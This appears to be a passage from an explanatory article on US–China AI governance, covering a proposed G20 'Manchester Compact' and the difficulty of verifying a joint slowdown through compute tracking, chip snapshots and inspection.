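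Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". On November 30 Burnham announced that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain has not announced any limit on the pace of development as part of the compact, and it cannot make other members accept the agreement.

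The G20 at least includes China. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's plan because it begins with a closed group of states. The paper argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people everywhere, and that states outside the group have less reason to accept inspection. Amodei would start with democracies because they could agree on rules while talks with China continued.

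### What verification would need

To verify a joint slowdown, two countries would first have to agree on what to measure. Inspectors would then need to know where the large collections of AI chips are and what they are used for, and each country would need a credible response to cheating.

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to find. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity supplier. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs a tenth of the power and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Records of chip sales would help inspectors find smaller sites, but they would help less once China makes more of its own chips.

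Even when inspectors know about a data centre, it is hard to tell what it is being used for, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training, and they would repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched the snapshots. This would require chips that their owner could not tamper with. It also would not detect more efficient training methods, which can speed up progress without more chips.

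Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. It expects serious international rules only after a crisis. Methods that let inspectors check a training run without taking the weights off the site might weaken the Chinese objection. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987, so rivals can accept intrusive checks, although missiles are easier to count than computations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

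Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American body is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China about risk, and that China has a similar problem. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Chinese university, notes that China has not publicly stated clear objectives for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda.

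If both countries paused AI development and China secretly resumed, the United States would still be ahead as long as it found out in less time than its lead, perhaps three to seven months. China has no lead, so if American companies cheated, every month of secret work would put it further behind. China therefore needs quicker and more thorough inspection than the United States does, but it may also be less willing to let inspectors in.
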